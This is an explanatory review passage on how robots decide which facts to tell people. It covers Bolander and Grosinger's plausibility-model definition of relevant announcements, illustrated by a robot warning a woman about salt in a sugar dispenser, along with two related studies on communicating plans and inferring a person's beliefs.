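*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) tested a robot's messages on people. Participants imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse and asking what it was doing. In each of 12 scenarios, they saw a picture and a description of the robot's plan, worded according to one of three strategies. They then chose one of three possible goals or said that they did not know. The study tested whether participants could predict the robot's goal, but they did not have to work with the robot.

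### Expectations and relevant announcements

A robot that corrected every false belief would soon become a nuisance. In Bolander and Grosinger's *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models* (2026), a robot called Rob helps a woman called Hanna. She thinks that a dispenser contains sugar when it contains salt, and that the blue car behind her house is red. Rob should tell her about the salt if she is about to put some in her coffee, but he may never need to mention the car.

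The models also rank each agent's worlds by plausibility. Hanna *believes* whatever is true in the most plausible of the worlds she cannot tell apart from the actual one. She can therefore believe there is sugar in the dispenser while salt remains possible. If Rob says it is salt, the update makes every salt world more plausible to her than every sugar world, without deleting any worlds, so she changes her mind. Carol, by contrast, was left with no possible worlds when Bob's statement contradicted what she believed.

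Rob also has to compare what Hanna thinks will happen with what she will believe once it has happened. After she tastes the coffee, she will know it is salty, so a robot that only checked her beliefs at that point would find no mistake. Bolander and Grosinger therefore give each agent two relations. One orders the outcomes by how plausible they seem in advance, and the other records which outcomes the agent will still be unable to tell apart afterwards.

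```
before she tastes it:   sugar  -- Hanna --  salt (actual)
after she tastes it:    sugar               salt (actual)
```

In both rows, Hanna found sugar the more plausible outcome in advance. An agent *expects* φ, written Exp_i φ, if φ is true in the most plausible of the worlds she could not rule out beforehand. In the second row, Hanna expects sugar but knows it is salt.

Putting a belief operator in front of an action does not always express an expectation. Suppose Hanna is about to toss a coin that she believes is biased towards heads. The correct formula for her expectation is [toss] Exp_Hanna heads, which depends on the most plausible outcome of the toss. B_Hanna [toss] heads is false, because it means that she believes the coin will land heads in every possible outcome, and she considers tails possible.

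### When an announcement is relevant

Let U describe what agent i wants to avoid, and let a₁, ..., aₙ be the actions that are about to happen. Write ⇑(i, φ) for telling i that φ. In state s, φ is a *relevant announcement* if

s ⊨ ¬U ∧ [a₁; ...; aₙ](U ∧ Exp_i ¬U) ∧ [⇑(i, φ); a₁; ...; aₙ](U → Exp_i U)

This combines three conditions:

- The undesirable situation has not happened yet.
- The actions will lead to it, although i expects that they will not.
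- If i hears φ first, she will expect it wherever the actions lead to it.

For Hanna, U is "Hanna is disgusted", and the actions are pouring from the dispenser into her coffee and taking a sip.

| What Hanna is about to do | What Rob could say | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Pour and sip | "The dispenser contains salt" | yes, because she will then expect to be disgusted |
| Pour and sip | "The car is blue" | no, because she will still expect to enjoy her coffee |
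| Go out without having coffee | "The dispenser contains salt" | no, because nothing undesirable will happen |

Rob gives Hanna a fact and leaves the decision to her. She can drink her coffee black or look for sugar elsewhere.

The definition does not require φ to be true. If Hanna also thought that the dispenser might contain soap, falsely telling her that it did would make her expect to be disgusted, so the lie would count as relevant. A designer who wants an honest robot has to add the requirement that the robot knows φ.

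After Hanna has poured the salt, Rob's announcement is still relevant because it can spare her the taste, but it can no longer save the coffee. After she has taken a sip, it is too late. Bolander and Grosinger suggest including "the coffee is salty" in U, so that Rob has to speak before she pours.

An announcement can also come too early. In their longer example, Hanna's backpack has a hole, and her raincoat has fallen out without her noticing. She may go hiking, where she would get wet, or stay at home with her tablet. The best time to mention the hole is when she picks up the backpack, because she is then certain to go hiking and can easily repair it. If she hears about it on the mountain, she has to go all the way home for her raincoat. That announcement still satisfies the definition, which does not measure the effort needed to avoid the problem.

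Hanna does not expect her tablet to run out of power while she reads, but it will if she stays at home. Bolander and Grosinger cannot find a relevant announcement in this case. They would like Rob to be able to say what will go wrong, but leave this kind of message to future work.

### Finding the right sentence

Bolander and Grosinger prove that if U is about basic facts and a relevant announcement exists, then one exists that mentions only basic facts. A computer can check whether there is one, and find it, in time polynomial in the size of U and of the model after all the actions.

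The method collects the worlds that could mislead i, which are those where at least one of the outcomes she finds most plausible avoids U. For each of these worlds, it writes a formula listing which basic facts are true there and which are false. The announcement is that none of these descriptions is correct. In the coffee example, the only such world is the one where the dispenser contains sugar and not salt. Rob therefore says "It is not the case that there is sugar and no salt", which in this model amounts to "There is salt".

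The result may be clumsy, and finding the shortest equivalent is NP-hard. The polynomial bound also depends on the size of the model after the actions, which can be much larger than the descriptions of the initial state and the actions.

The method assumes that Rob already knows what Hanna is going to do. Bolander and Grosinger propose that he could learn her habits or try to recognise her goals, but they have not built this in. The work consists of definitions, proofs and worked examples, and they plan to implement it on a robot. They have not tested whether people find the announcements helpful or trust the robot as completely as Hanna trusts Rob.

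*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) takes a less formal approach to the same problem. A robot keeps one map of where objects are and another estimating where a person believes they are. It lists each object on its own map that is far from any object of the same kind on the person's map. It then gives the list and the person's current activity to a language model, which selects the objects the robot should mention.

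The researchers tried asking the model about the whole list at once and about each object separately. They compared its choices with a table they had written of which kinds of object matter for which activity. Their test therefore measures whether the model agrees with the researchers about what is relevant, not whether the messages help anyone.
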